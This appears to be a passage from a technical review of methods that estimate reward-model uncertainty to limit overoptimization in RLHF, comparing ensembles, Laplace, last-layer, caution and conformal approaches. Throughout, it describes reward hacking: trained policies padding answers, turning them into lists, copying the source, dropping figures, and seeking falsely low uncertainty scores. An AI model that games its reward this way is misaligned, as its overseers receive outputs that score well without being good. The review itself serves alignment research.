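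In the PPO experiments without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. On noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that coefficient significantly lowered the final gold score. At every KL coefficient tried, the conservative rules matched or beat the average single model.

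That comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of combining five models, so the plain mean of the five is a better baseline for judging the penalty. On noisy labels, the mean reached its best final score with a KL coefficient of 0.1, while the conservative rules did best with 0.01. The uncertainty penalty therefore replaced much of the KL penalty, which is some evidence that the models disagreed where their rewards were unreliable.

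Disagreement also rose during training. When the policy maximized the mean, the variance between members grew almost threefold on clean labels and about 2.5-fold on noisy ones. With the variance rule at $\lambda = 0.1$, it grew by only about 20 percent on noisy labels. These figures are averages over all responses at each step, so they do not show whether the most overrated responses had the most disagreement. The variance rule trains the policy to keep this variance low, so the smaller rise is expected, and only the gold score shows that it helped.

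In these experiments, ensembles of four and five members performed similarly, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. However, the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a value that suits one reward model may not suit another.

### Errors that every member shares

A synthetic gold model makes the problem easier because its labels are correct by definition and the added noise is unrelated to the content of the responses. Human annotators can have consistent biases that every reward model learns. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles.

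They pretrained T5, a family of language models, from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, producing 25 reward models per size. They compared "pretrain ensembles", whose members come from different pretraining runs, with "finetune ensembles", whose members share one. One judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. Another was PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on them.

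The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when used to select responses. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model also scored its choices too highly, so an ensemble whose members share one pretraining run tends to miss part of the error.

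Pretrain ensembles gave the best policies. In best-of-N selection on the Reddit summaries, the larger T5 judge preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's in 85.3 percent of cases with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with the mean of a finetune ensemble, and 90 percent with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. Penalizing disagreement added little. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation, but the plain mean was usually best or close to it. The conservative rules were slightly ahead only for the smaller models on summarization.

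Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when the models were the smallest size. More declines appeared with PaLM 2 as the judge than with the T5 judge, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences shares some of the reward models' errors.

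Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies that no ensemble had prevented, and found five:

- **Lists.** About 8 percent of answers in the helpfulness data were lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers were.
- **Length.** Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- **Copying.** The longest sequence that these summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
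- **Brevity.** When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became much shorter.
- **Missing numbers.** The same news summaries contained fewer figures, which removes one way to be wrong.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the pattern with a convergence theorem. Adding members removes independent errors, but the policy converges to the optimal policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

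Disagreement can grow in such cases and still be far too small to offset the error. Suppose five reward models add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for each extra unit of length, although extra length is worth nothing. For an answer 10 units longer than usual, the average overrating is 10 points, but the standard deviation between members is only about 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance rule subtracts 0.25 points, and the penalized reward keeps rising until the answer is 200 units longer than usual. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where small changes alter the preferred response, but that a policy can move into regions where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

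Later work tried to reduce the computing resources ensembles need by having their members share most of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarizes a comparison in which ensembles of adapters were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

### A Laplace approximation over adapter weights

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained reward model. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a 70-million-parameter model with adapters in the usual way, then fitted a normal distribution around the final adapter weights. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\alpha$ the precision of the prior. The covariance of the weights is $\Sigma = (H + \alpha I)^{-1}$, and the variance of a response's reward is

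$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y).$$

The gradient $g$ measures how strongly the response's score depends on each adapter weight. Suppose the score depends on only one weight, with a gradient of 2 and $\alpha = 1$. If the comparisons contribute a curvature of 99, the weight's variance is $1/(1 + 99) = 0.01$ and the reward's standard deviation is $2\sqrt{0.01} = 0.2$. If they contribute no curvature, the variance is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. The standard deviation therefore shrinks as relevant comparisons accumulate, unlike the widths of most variational reward models. Computing $g$ requires a backward pass for every response in addition to the forward pass.

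Yang and colleagues subtracted either $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ or $k\Lambda$ from the score, for several values of $k$. They tested both penalties with best-of-12,500 on 1,000 prompts, using the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. Without a penalty, the gold score fell at large N. Both penalties reduced this drop, and the variance penalty, $k\Lambda$, did slightly better. The penalty also grew with N, as expected if selection increasingly favors unfamiliar responses. The paper presents these gains as curves, without a numerical summary.

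An ensemble without any penalty did much better than a single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. The formula for the combined variance assumes that the members' errors are independent, so averaging five members with a variance of 1 each gives a variance of 0.2. But all five were trained on the same comparisons, so a feature that those comparisons never tested is uncertain in all of them, and averaging does not reduce that uncertainty. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' scores. A larger $k$ can correct the overall scale but cannot account for this disagreement.

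In one example of severe overoptimization from the paper, a policy trained with PPO was asked for a company that gives back to the community and repeated phrases such as "ensure integrity and quality" at length. This response received a learned reward of 7.1 but a gold reward of −0.9. According to the paper's conclusion, the Laplace method helped in reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-N. The reported experiments therefore do not compare the method with a stronger KL penalty.

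### Last-layer uncertainty and an adversary

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used only the last layer. Let $e(x,y)$ be the feature vector that the reward head turns into a score. Their uncertainty is

$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \alpha I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

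where the sum runs over all the responses in the comparisons and $b$ sets the width of the confidence region. Their proof that $U$ bounds the error, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network. The formula is cheap. With 4,096 features it takes about 17 million multiplications per response, whereas a 7-billion-parameter network needs billions for every token.

$M$ is built from the features of individual responses, not from the feature differences between compared responses. Suppose the two responses in every training pair have equal length, but lengths vary widely between pairs. The comparisons then provide no evidence about whether longer answers are better. $M$ is still large in the direction of length, so the formula gives long answers a small uncertainty. A matrix built from feature differences, such as the one in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's guarantee, would give them a large uncertainty.

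Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct check of whether uncertainty rose where the learned reward was wrong. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies against a reward model of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model as judge, and recorded responses every ten steps. Last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap between learned and gold reward on both dialogue and summaries. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise consistently with the gap on summaries, and using five such models did not help.

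This supports the last-layer formula, but less strongly than it first appears, because the gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow as training continues. Any other quantity that grows during training, such as the KL divergence from the starting policy, would also correlate with the gap. Showing that a penalty targets the right responses would require comparing responses to the same prompt at the same stage of training.

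Zhang and colleagues then let an adversary choose the reward head. In their method, AdvPO, the adversary picks the weights $\phi$ within the confidence region that are worst for the policy as a whole. Let $d$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of a set of reference responses. The worst case is

$$\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M \le b} \phi^\top d = \hat\phi^\top d - b\,\sqrt{d^\top M^{-1} d}.$$

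This penalizes the average shift in features. If half of the policy's responses are one unit longer than the reference responses and half are one unit shorter, the average shift is zero and so is the penalty. Subtracting $U$ from each response's reward would penalize both halves. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. The reference responses also serve as the baseline in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's guarantee, so uncertainty about a constant added to every reward cancels.

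For the final test, they used human preferences and judged the responses with a combination of GPT-4 and human labelling. The table gives the percentages won and lost, with ties making up most of the rest:

| Method | Opponent | Dialogue, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Last-layer penalty on each response | PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | Penalty from three 3B models | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
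| AdvPO | PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

On dialogue, the penalty leads ordinary PPO by only 6.5 points. The standard error is about 5.5 points if each comparison used 200 prompts, as the percentages, reported in steps of 0.5, suggest. On summaries, much of AdvPO's lead over PPO comes from the reference responses, since giving PPO the same references cuts the lead from 57 points to 16. Without the references, AdvPO lost to the full method by 57 points, the same margin as PPO, so the adversary alone may add little on this dataset.

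None of the listed baselines is PPO with a larger KL coefficient. This matters because in the experiment with the gold model, AdvPO kept the policy at a small KL divergence, where the gold reward was still high. A larger coefficient would also have kept the divergence small, although perhaps with a lower gold reward.

### Weighting the KL penalty by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues left the reward unchanged and made the KL penalty depend on uncertainty. Their objective is

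$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

Raising the probability of a response costs more if its reward is uncertain. The exact solution for a prompt is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \mu_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\Big),$$

where the constant $\mu_x$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The published solution omits $\mu_x$, which would make the policy depend on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. The objective itself does not depend on it. It also favors certain responses when all rewards are equal. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with variances of 1 and 4, the optimal policy gives the first a probability of 74 percent.

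To measure risk, they trained 80 policies with each method and counted how many scored below the reference policy. The policies were GPT-2 models, ten 2-billion-parameter reward models supplied the variance, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. Of the policies trained using the variance, 5 percent scored below the reference, compared with 29 percent for ordinary PPO. Using the variance made the outcome more predictable, but the average scores, 0.34 and 0.31, did not differ significantly.

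In the other six settings, the policy was Mistral 7B or a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a large language model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a reward interval for each response. The risk fell in all six, in the best case from 36 to 7 percent. But the training reward was a random draw from this interval and the "true" reward was its midpoint, so no independent judge was involved. The language model was prompted to give wider intervals where people would disagree more, so the width describes aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces rewards where annotators disagree, as well as where the members of an ensemble do. Either method can discourage a policy from giving responses that people disagree about, even if the reward model scores them accurately.

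The comparison may also reflect a stronger KL penalty overall. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the published algorithm weights the KL term 33 times as heavily as ordinary PPO does. Banerjee and colleagues found that the benefit shrank when they narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, and attributed this to smaller differences between the variances. Earlier simulations by Banerjee and Gopalan fit that explanation, because the benefit was smaller when the variances were similar, even though their average was higher. But narrowing the scale also lowers the variances. Running PPO with a constant coefficient equal to the average variance would separate the two explanations.

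### What a variational reward model has to match

The experiments differ in how well they test the uncertainty:

| Experiment | Did uncertainty rise with overoptimization? | Main settings to tune | Result at the highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Average variance rose 2.5 to 3 times when the policy maximized the mean | λ and the KL coefficient | No decline in best-of-12,500 with a conservative rule; PPO also needed a small KL penalty |
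| Eisenstein and colleagues | Models increasingly disagreed, but all rewarded the same five changes | Aggregation rule and KL coefficient | Pretrain ensembles declined least often; shared errors remained |
| Yang and colleagues | The penalty grew with N | k | Less overoptimization in best-of-12,500 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, with the gap between learned and gold reward | Width b, KL coefficient and reference responses | AdvPO stayed at a small KL divergence |

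A variational model with one encoder is at a disadvantage in detecting errors that its samples share. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, even fine-tuning five copies of a pretrained model produced too little disagreement. Samples from a single encoder may be even more alike because they pass through the same features and the same decoder. The model's width for list-like or overlong answers would have to be large for some other reason, such as their distance from the training responses in its latent space.

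A variational penalty most needs to beat the plain mean of an ensemble, with the KL coefficient tuned separately for each method. The mean doesn't penalize disagreement, yet it produced much of the gain in Coste and colleagues' experiments and nearly all of it in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. If a variational model beats only a single reward model, the improvement could come from better average scores rather than from the penalty.

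The optimization pressure must also be high enough for the unpenalized reward to fail. Coste and colleagues plot PPO runs up to a KL divergence of 150, but they estimate it as half the average squared log ratio between the trained and initial policies' probabilities. This estimate exaggerates large divergences when applied to whole responses. If every response had a log ratio of 17, the true divergence would be 17 nats and the estimate about 145. Best-of-N avoids this problem because N sets the pressure directly.

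## Policy experiments with uncertainty predicted by the reward network

Since 2024, several methods have trained the reward network, or a small network attached to it, to output an uncertainty along with the score. None outputs a variational posterior, but like amortized variational models, they extrapolate a new response's uncertainty from their training data. This uncertainty is meant to be used during policy optimization, whereas BNRM and InfoRM leave the widths of their predicted distributions out of the reward.

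### Widths learned from ratings

The simplest version adds a second output to the reward head. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on responses that annotators had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. For each quality, the network outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a rating $R$ is, apart from a constant,

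$$\log s + \frac{(R-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

If similar responses get ratings of 2 and 4 equally often, this loss is smallest at $m = 3$ and $s = 1$. A thousand more ratings in the same proportion would not change $s$. The width $s$ therefore measures aleatoric uncertainty, as Lou and colleagues say. They measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between three such models.

Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a reward from the distribution and minimizing its squared error. On average that loss is $(m-R)^2 + s^2$, so minimizing it pushes every width $s$ towards zero. This loss still gave the best rankings. With one starting model, it reached 89.9 percent on RewardBench, compared with 88.3 for a head without a width and 87.6 for the likelihood loss. They used the likelihood loss wherever they needed the uncertainty.

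The reward network predicted greater uncertainty on arithmetic prompts, which served as a stand-in for unfamiliar data, and accuracy on held-out comparisons rose when uncertain responses were discarded. However, the arithmetic test compares uncertainty across prompts, while an uncertainty penalty affects the policy only through differences between responses to the same prompt.

In the PPO experiment, the policy received a penalty for any response whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting policy in 60.2 percent of cases. This rate was higher with all three thresholds tried, and highest with the loosest, 50. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 compared only finished policies, so the experiment does not show whether the penalized responses were the ones the reward model overrated. Penalizing the same share of responses at random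 would have tested that.

### Widths learned from comparisons alone

PURM, a reward model from 2025, does without ratings. It gives each response a normal distribution over rewards and predicts a comparison by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the two distributions. But comparisons provide little information about the scale of the widths. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove this for a closely related model, in which

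$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Multiplying every mean and every width by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. PURM's logistic function fixes the scale in principle, but only weakly, since larger differences between the means can offset larger widths.

This is an error of scale, which a tuned penalty coefficient can correct. A more serious problem for a pessimistic penalty is that the widths in these models represent how inconsistently annotators judge a response. A response that sometimes loses to weak responses and sometimes beats strong ones gets a large width. More comparisons make the estimate of that inconsistency more precise but do not reduce the width.

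PURM does not penalize the width directly. Its uncertainty measure is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. One standard measure of overlap, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m_1-m_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

for two normal distributions. It doesn't change when all means and widths grow by the same factor, which avoids part of the scale problem. However, it falls as the means move apart:

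| Response compared with one of mean 0 and width 1 | Overlap |
|---|---:|
| Mean 1, width 1 | 0.88 |
| Mean 8, width 1 | 0.0003 |
| Mean 8, width 8 | 0.39 |

The last response is by far the most uncertain of the three, but its overlap is less than half that of the first. A policy can therefore reduce this kind of penalty by finding responses with extremely high scores, which are the most likely to be overrated.

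PURM subtracts its uncertainty from the reward during PPO. In its published experiments, this penalty delayed reward hacking and led to a higher final reward than the baselines. A stronger KL penalty can also delay reward hacking, so the methods should be compared at equal KL divergence rather than at equal numbers of training steps.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response passes them with probabilities of 69 and 31 percent, its quality has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 2. In practice, they got the labels by applying thresholds to the scores of another reward model or a language model judge. Each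 response has one fixed pair of labels, so the standard deviation partly reflects how much those scores vary between responses that the network represents similarly. Their method improved PPO and best-of-N selection on datasets with frequent disagreement, although the extra labels may account for some of the gain.

A single normal distribution also can't distinguish a split between two groups of annotators from general confusion. *PRISM*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, uses a mixture of several normal distributions. The components are meant to represent conflicting preferences, and their variances are meant to represent uncertainty. The variances control how much the policy relies on each reward.

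### Prediction error as a sign of unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid preference labels altogether when estimating uncertainty. Their method for best-of-N selection, called caution, reverses an old technique for exploration, in which an agent seeks out situations that a small network predicts badly. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model and take the hidden state $T(x,y)$ from one of its layers.
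2. Sample responses from the starting policy and train a second, smaller network $P(x,y)$ to reproduce their hidden states.
3. For each new candidate, compute the squared error $\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$. It tends to be small for responses like those in step 2 and larger for unusual ones.
4. Select the candidate with the highest score after subtracting a multiple of this error.

The hidden state is a fixed function of the text, so annotator disagreement does not affect the error. Training on more responses of a given type reduces the error on that type. The signal is epistemic in this respect, but it measures uncertainty about a response's features, not about its reward. If the starting policy often produces a kind of response that the reward model overrates, the second network learns to reproduce the features of those responses, so the penalty on them is small.

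The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and counted a response as good if its final answer was correct. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512:

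| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Prediction error | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Caution clearly reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. On GSM8K, the combined rule still lost 1.5 points between its best N and N = 512, although the paper describes steady improvement.

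Selecting the most predictable response, with no reward at all (the middle row), did nearly as well as the combined rule on GSM8K and better on the other two datasets. This complicates the case for pessimism, because most of the benefit on these tasks came from preferring typical responses rather than from correcting a useful reward where it was uncertain. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, also favors typical responses and would be a natural baseline. Format may matter too. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and pessimism lowered it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it lacked that format.

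Predicting the hidden states more accurately did not improve the detection of unusual responses. Small predictors had errors of 0.24 to 0.28 on the hidden states and gave 81.3 to 82.2 percent accuracy at the largest N. Larger predictors halved the error to 0.127 but gave only 78.4 to 80.2 percent accuracy, because they also reproduced the features of unusual responses. The uncertainty therefore depends on the predictor's size and training as well as on the data. The choice of target matters more, since accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent when the target was a random network instead of the reward model.

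*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) instead applies pessimism to the selection rule, keeping the distribution of selected responses close to the starting policy's. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative because it limits unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them.

### What the theory of caution assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified model. Each response is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and the true and learned rewards are both linear. The two rewards agree in a small set of familiar directions. No other direction affects the true reward, but the learned reward has nonzero weight on some of them.

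Let $\rho$ be the standard deviation of the learned reward's error divided by that of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-N achieves a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ of the best possible gain, which is 32 percent at $\rho = 3$. This fraction does not depend on N, so the true reward keeps rising as N grows, and the model cannot reproduce the declines in the experiments.

With caution, the shortfall against the best candidate is at most

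$$\lambda\big(\sqrt{V} + 2\varepsilon\big),$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the responses in unfamiliar directions, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the uncertainty estimate, and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ must be at least the size of the mistaken weights. (The published bound multiplies $\sqrt V$ by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is correct only for a single direction.) The bound does not grow with N, whereas the best possible gain does, so caution must eventually win. "Eventually" can be a long way off. With 100 unfamiliar directions of variance 1 and mistaken weights of total size 3, the bound is 30 points. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 512 responses is only about 3 points above average.

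The proof also assumes that the predictor trains only on responses that lie entirely in the familiar directions, so it learns nothing about other directions. In the experiments, however, the predictor trains on samples from the same policy that later supplies the candidates. With enough capacity and data, it would learn every direction that policy produces, and the penalty would disappear. The weaker results with larger predictors are consistent with this.

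### Quantiles and conformal calibration

UARM, from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is the only one of these methods with a coverage guarantee. It learns from ratings, like the network heads in Lou and colleagues' work, but predicts quantiles instead of a mean and a standard deviation. If the quantiles define ten intervals, each interval should contain a tenth of the ratings that similar responses receive. UARM uses the median as the reward.

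A trained network's quantiles may be wrong, so UARM corrects them by conformal calibration, a general method for giving any predictor valid intervals. It needs $n$ rated responses that played no part in training. For each one, let $S_i$ be the number of neighboring intervals that UARM must join, starting from the narrowest such block, before the block contains the rating. Choose

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

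and let $\hat m$ be the $k$-th smallest of these scores. The interval for a new response is its narrowest block of $\hat m$ neighboring intervals.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Suppose the calibration responses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new response's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, apart from ties. Its interval contains the rating whenever its rank is at most $k$, so

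$$P(\text{rating in interval}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 calibration responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90 and the probability is at least 90 percent. The argument holds however bad the network is, because a bad network gets wider intervals.

The conformal coverage guarantee does not hold after policy training. Training steers the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly, whereas the calibration responses were not selected by score. A response from the trained policy is therefore more likely than a calibration response to have a large error, and the rank of its error among the calibration errors is no longer uniform. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses and equal stated widths, conformal calibration would widen every interval by the same factor, which would restore average coverage but not coverage of the top-scored response.

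The intervals also cover ratings, not true quality. If annotators disagree about a response, its interval has to be wide even when the model's estimate of the average rating is exact. Pan and colleagues prove a second theorem about coverage for individual responses, but it assumes that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones. In that limit, the interval's width reflects only aleatoric uncertainty.

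### Smaller updates instead of lower rewards

UARM uses its widths in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. UARM changes the advantage to

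$$\tilde A_i = \frac{v}{v + u_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $u_i$ is the response's uncertainty, computed from its interval, and $v$ is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average of $u_i^2$.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group mean is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives these two answers advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. If $u^2$ is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three, the advantages become about −0.22 and +0.40. Training then still reinforces the padded answer, though much less, and discourages the good answer slightly more. The factor that multiplies each advantage is always positive, so it can't change the advantage's sign. A pessimistic reward can change the sign because it changes the scores themselves. Subtracting $1.645\,u$ from each score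 lowers the padded answer to 3.6 and the good one to 6.4.

UARM's rule is therefore neutral about uncertainty, not pessimistic, because it also weakens the correction of uncertain responses that score badly. One very uncertain response can stop learning for its whole group. If $u^2$ for the padded answer were 180, the average of $u_i^2$ would exceed the variance of the rewards and all four advantages would be close to zero. This may happen more often than intended, because the published formula divides the full width of the interval by 1.645, instead of half the width as a normal distribution requires, which makes every $u^2$ four times too large.

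Pan and colleagues trained no policy and reported no coverage in their experiments, although their abstract states that UARM reduces reward hacking. They measured how well each method predicts ratings on the half of the test set where that method is least uncertain. On UltraFeedback, UARM explained 79.4 percent of the variance in ratings on this half, compared with 77.0 percent for the best competing method. A method can improve this score by identifying responses whose ratings are easy to predict, which is useful but does not require estimating epistemic uncertainty. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy optimization may make the intervals unreliable.

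Conformal methods can also be applied earlier, to the training data. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) uses them to assess how reliable the answers in each comparison are and weights the data accordingly. This weighting does not address the responses the policy generates later.

### What valid intervals would require

Protein designers face the same difficulty when they train a model on measured proteins and use it to propose better ones. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call it feedback covariate shift, in which the choice of new inputs depends on the training data but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. They sampled designs with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the model's prediction. The optimal RLHF policy has the same form, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and the reference policy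 as an extra factor.

Their remedy weights each calibration point by how much more probable it is under the new distribution than under the old one. For a language model, the weight of a response would be

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the policy that wrote the calibration responses. Both probabilities are computable if one model wrote them all, but not if they come from a mixture of people and unknown models. The theorem also requires that the new policy never produce a response that was impossible under the old one.

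The full method would require retraining the reward model and the policy for each calibration point and each possible label. Fannjiang and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it sets the calibration data aside before any training. The policy is then independent of those data, so a single set of weights is enough.

The number of labels is a harder constraint. The new response also counts in the weighted calculation, with an unknown score. If its share of the total weight exceeds $\alpha$, the interval has to be infinite. The calibration weights average about 1, so a finite 90 percent interval requires

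$$w \le \frac{n}{9}.$$

With 1,000 labelled responses, the limit is 111. A policy exceeds this limit on a 400-token answer if it raises each token's probability by an average of 1.2 percent. Best-of-N raises a response's probability by a factor of at most N, so best-of-512 could need about 4,600 labelled responses and best-of-12,500 about 112,500. The data do not support a finite interval beyond the limit, but a penalty based on an infinite one would rule out the response.

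Using the intervals to train the policy creates a further dependence. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) shows that conformal prediction extends in theory to every kind of dependence, but the general case requires far too much computation to be practical. The paper also derives practical versions for some shifts that a learning system itself causes, but these cover only a policy fixed without looking at the intervals. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) states that using prediction sets to choose the policy "nullifies coverage guarantees".

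*Conformal Policy Control* therefore limits the policy instead of widening the intervals. It starts from a policy known to be safe and caps how many times more probable the new policy can make any output. It uses labelled data from the safe policy to find the largest cap that keeps the average of a chosen loss below a limit. In RLHF, the reference policy could serve as the safe policy, and the loss could be 1 when the pessimistic reward exceeds the gold reward and 0 otherwise. Developers would need gold labels for a sample of the reference policy's responses, and that policy would already have to meet the limit. With a cap of 111, a flaw that occurs in one of 100,000 reference responses could occur in at most about one of 900 new ones. The guarantee would limit only how often the pessimistic reward is too high, so a few very large errors could remain.

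If developers also retrain the reward model on the policy's responses, each round depends on all the earlier ones. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that importance ratios alone do not account for this dependence. The simplest valid procedure is to stop training, draw a few hundred new responses from the finished policy, score them with a gold judge, and calibrate on those scores. The resulting intervals are valid on average for that policy, but not for one trained further against them.

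### Low uncertainty as a target for the policy

Subtracting uncertainty from the reward gives the policy a second way to raise its score, which is to find responses whose stated uncertainty is too low. The methods differ in how it could do this:

| Method | What the signal measures | Test under optimization | How a policy could get a falsely low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance head | Spread of ratings (aleatoric) | GPT-4 preferences after PPO | Imitate the style of responses on which raters agree |
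| PURM | Overlap of reward distributions (mainly aleatoric) | Onset of reward hacking in PPO | Push the score far above those of other responses |
| Caution | Unfamiliar features (epistemic, but not about the reward) | Correct answers in best-of-512 | Keep a familiar form while exploiting an error common in ordinary responses |
| UARM | Spread of ratings, recalibrated (aleatoric) | None | Imitate the style of responses on which raters agree |

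The caution experiments put little optimization pressure on the uncertainty estimate. Best-of-512 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats from the original policy, and all the candidates come from that unmodified policy, whereas reinforcement learning could change the policy over thousands of steps to produce text that the predictor reproduces well.

Random error in the predicted widths can by itself undermine an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the reward errors on 10,000 unfamiliar responses all have a standard deviation of 3. The network predicts a width of 3 multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The median predicted width is correct, but the smallest of the 10,000 is about 0.44. That response would receive a smaller penalty than an ordinary one with a correct width of 0.5. A policy optimized for high scores and small widths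 will tend to find such responses.

Gold labels could test whether the policy has learned to exploit the uncertainty estimate if the judge separately scored the trained policy's responses with the lowest predicted uncertainty. The policy has learned to do so if the reward network's errors on these responses are much larger than the predicted uncertainty, while the same predicted uncertainty was accurate for the starting policy's responses.
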